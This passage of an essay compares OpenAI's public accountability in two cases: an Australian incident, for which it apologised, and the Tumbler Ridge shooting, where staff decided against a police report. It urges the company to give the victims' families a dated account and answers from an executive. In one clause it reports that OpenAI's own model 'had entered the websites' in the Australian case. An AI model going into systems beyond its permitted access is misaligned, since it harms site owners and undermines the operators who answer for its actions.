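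The facts were also easier to establish in Australia, because OpenAI's own model had entered the websites and the company held the records. At Tumbler Ridge, someone else committed the killings, the police were investigating, and what the company could have prevented is disputed. Privacy law may also have limited what OpenAI could say about a user's conversations. These are fair reasons for OpenAI to be cautious in what it said about the shooting, but much weaker reasons for saying nothing about how its staff made their own decision.

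OpenAI may also have learned from experience. The Australian apology came five months after the letter to Tumbler Ridge and two months after the company's disputed handling of the Hugging Face breach. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much each reason mattered.

OpenAI could still give the families much of what it gave Australia. It could send them a dated statement of what staff saw in June 2025, who decided against a police report and why, and how the company missed the second account. An executive with authority to make commitments could then answer their written questions, or meet those who want a meeting, with an independent facilitator and no waiver required. The company's lawyers would object that the answers could become evidence. But the families' lawyers will ask for most of the same facts in any trial, whether in California or British Columbia,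 and the families would otherwise wait years to learn them.
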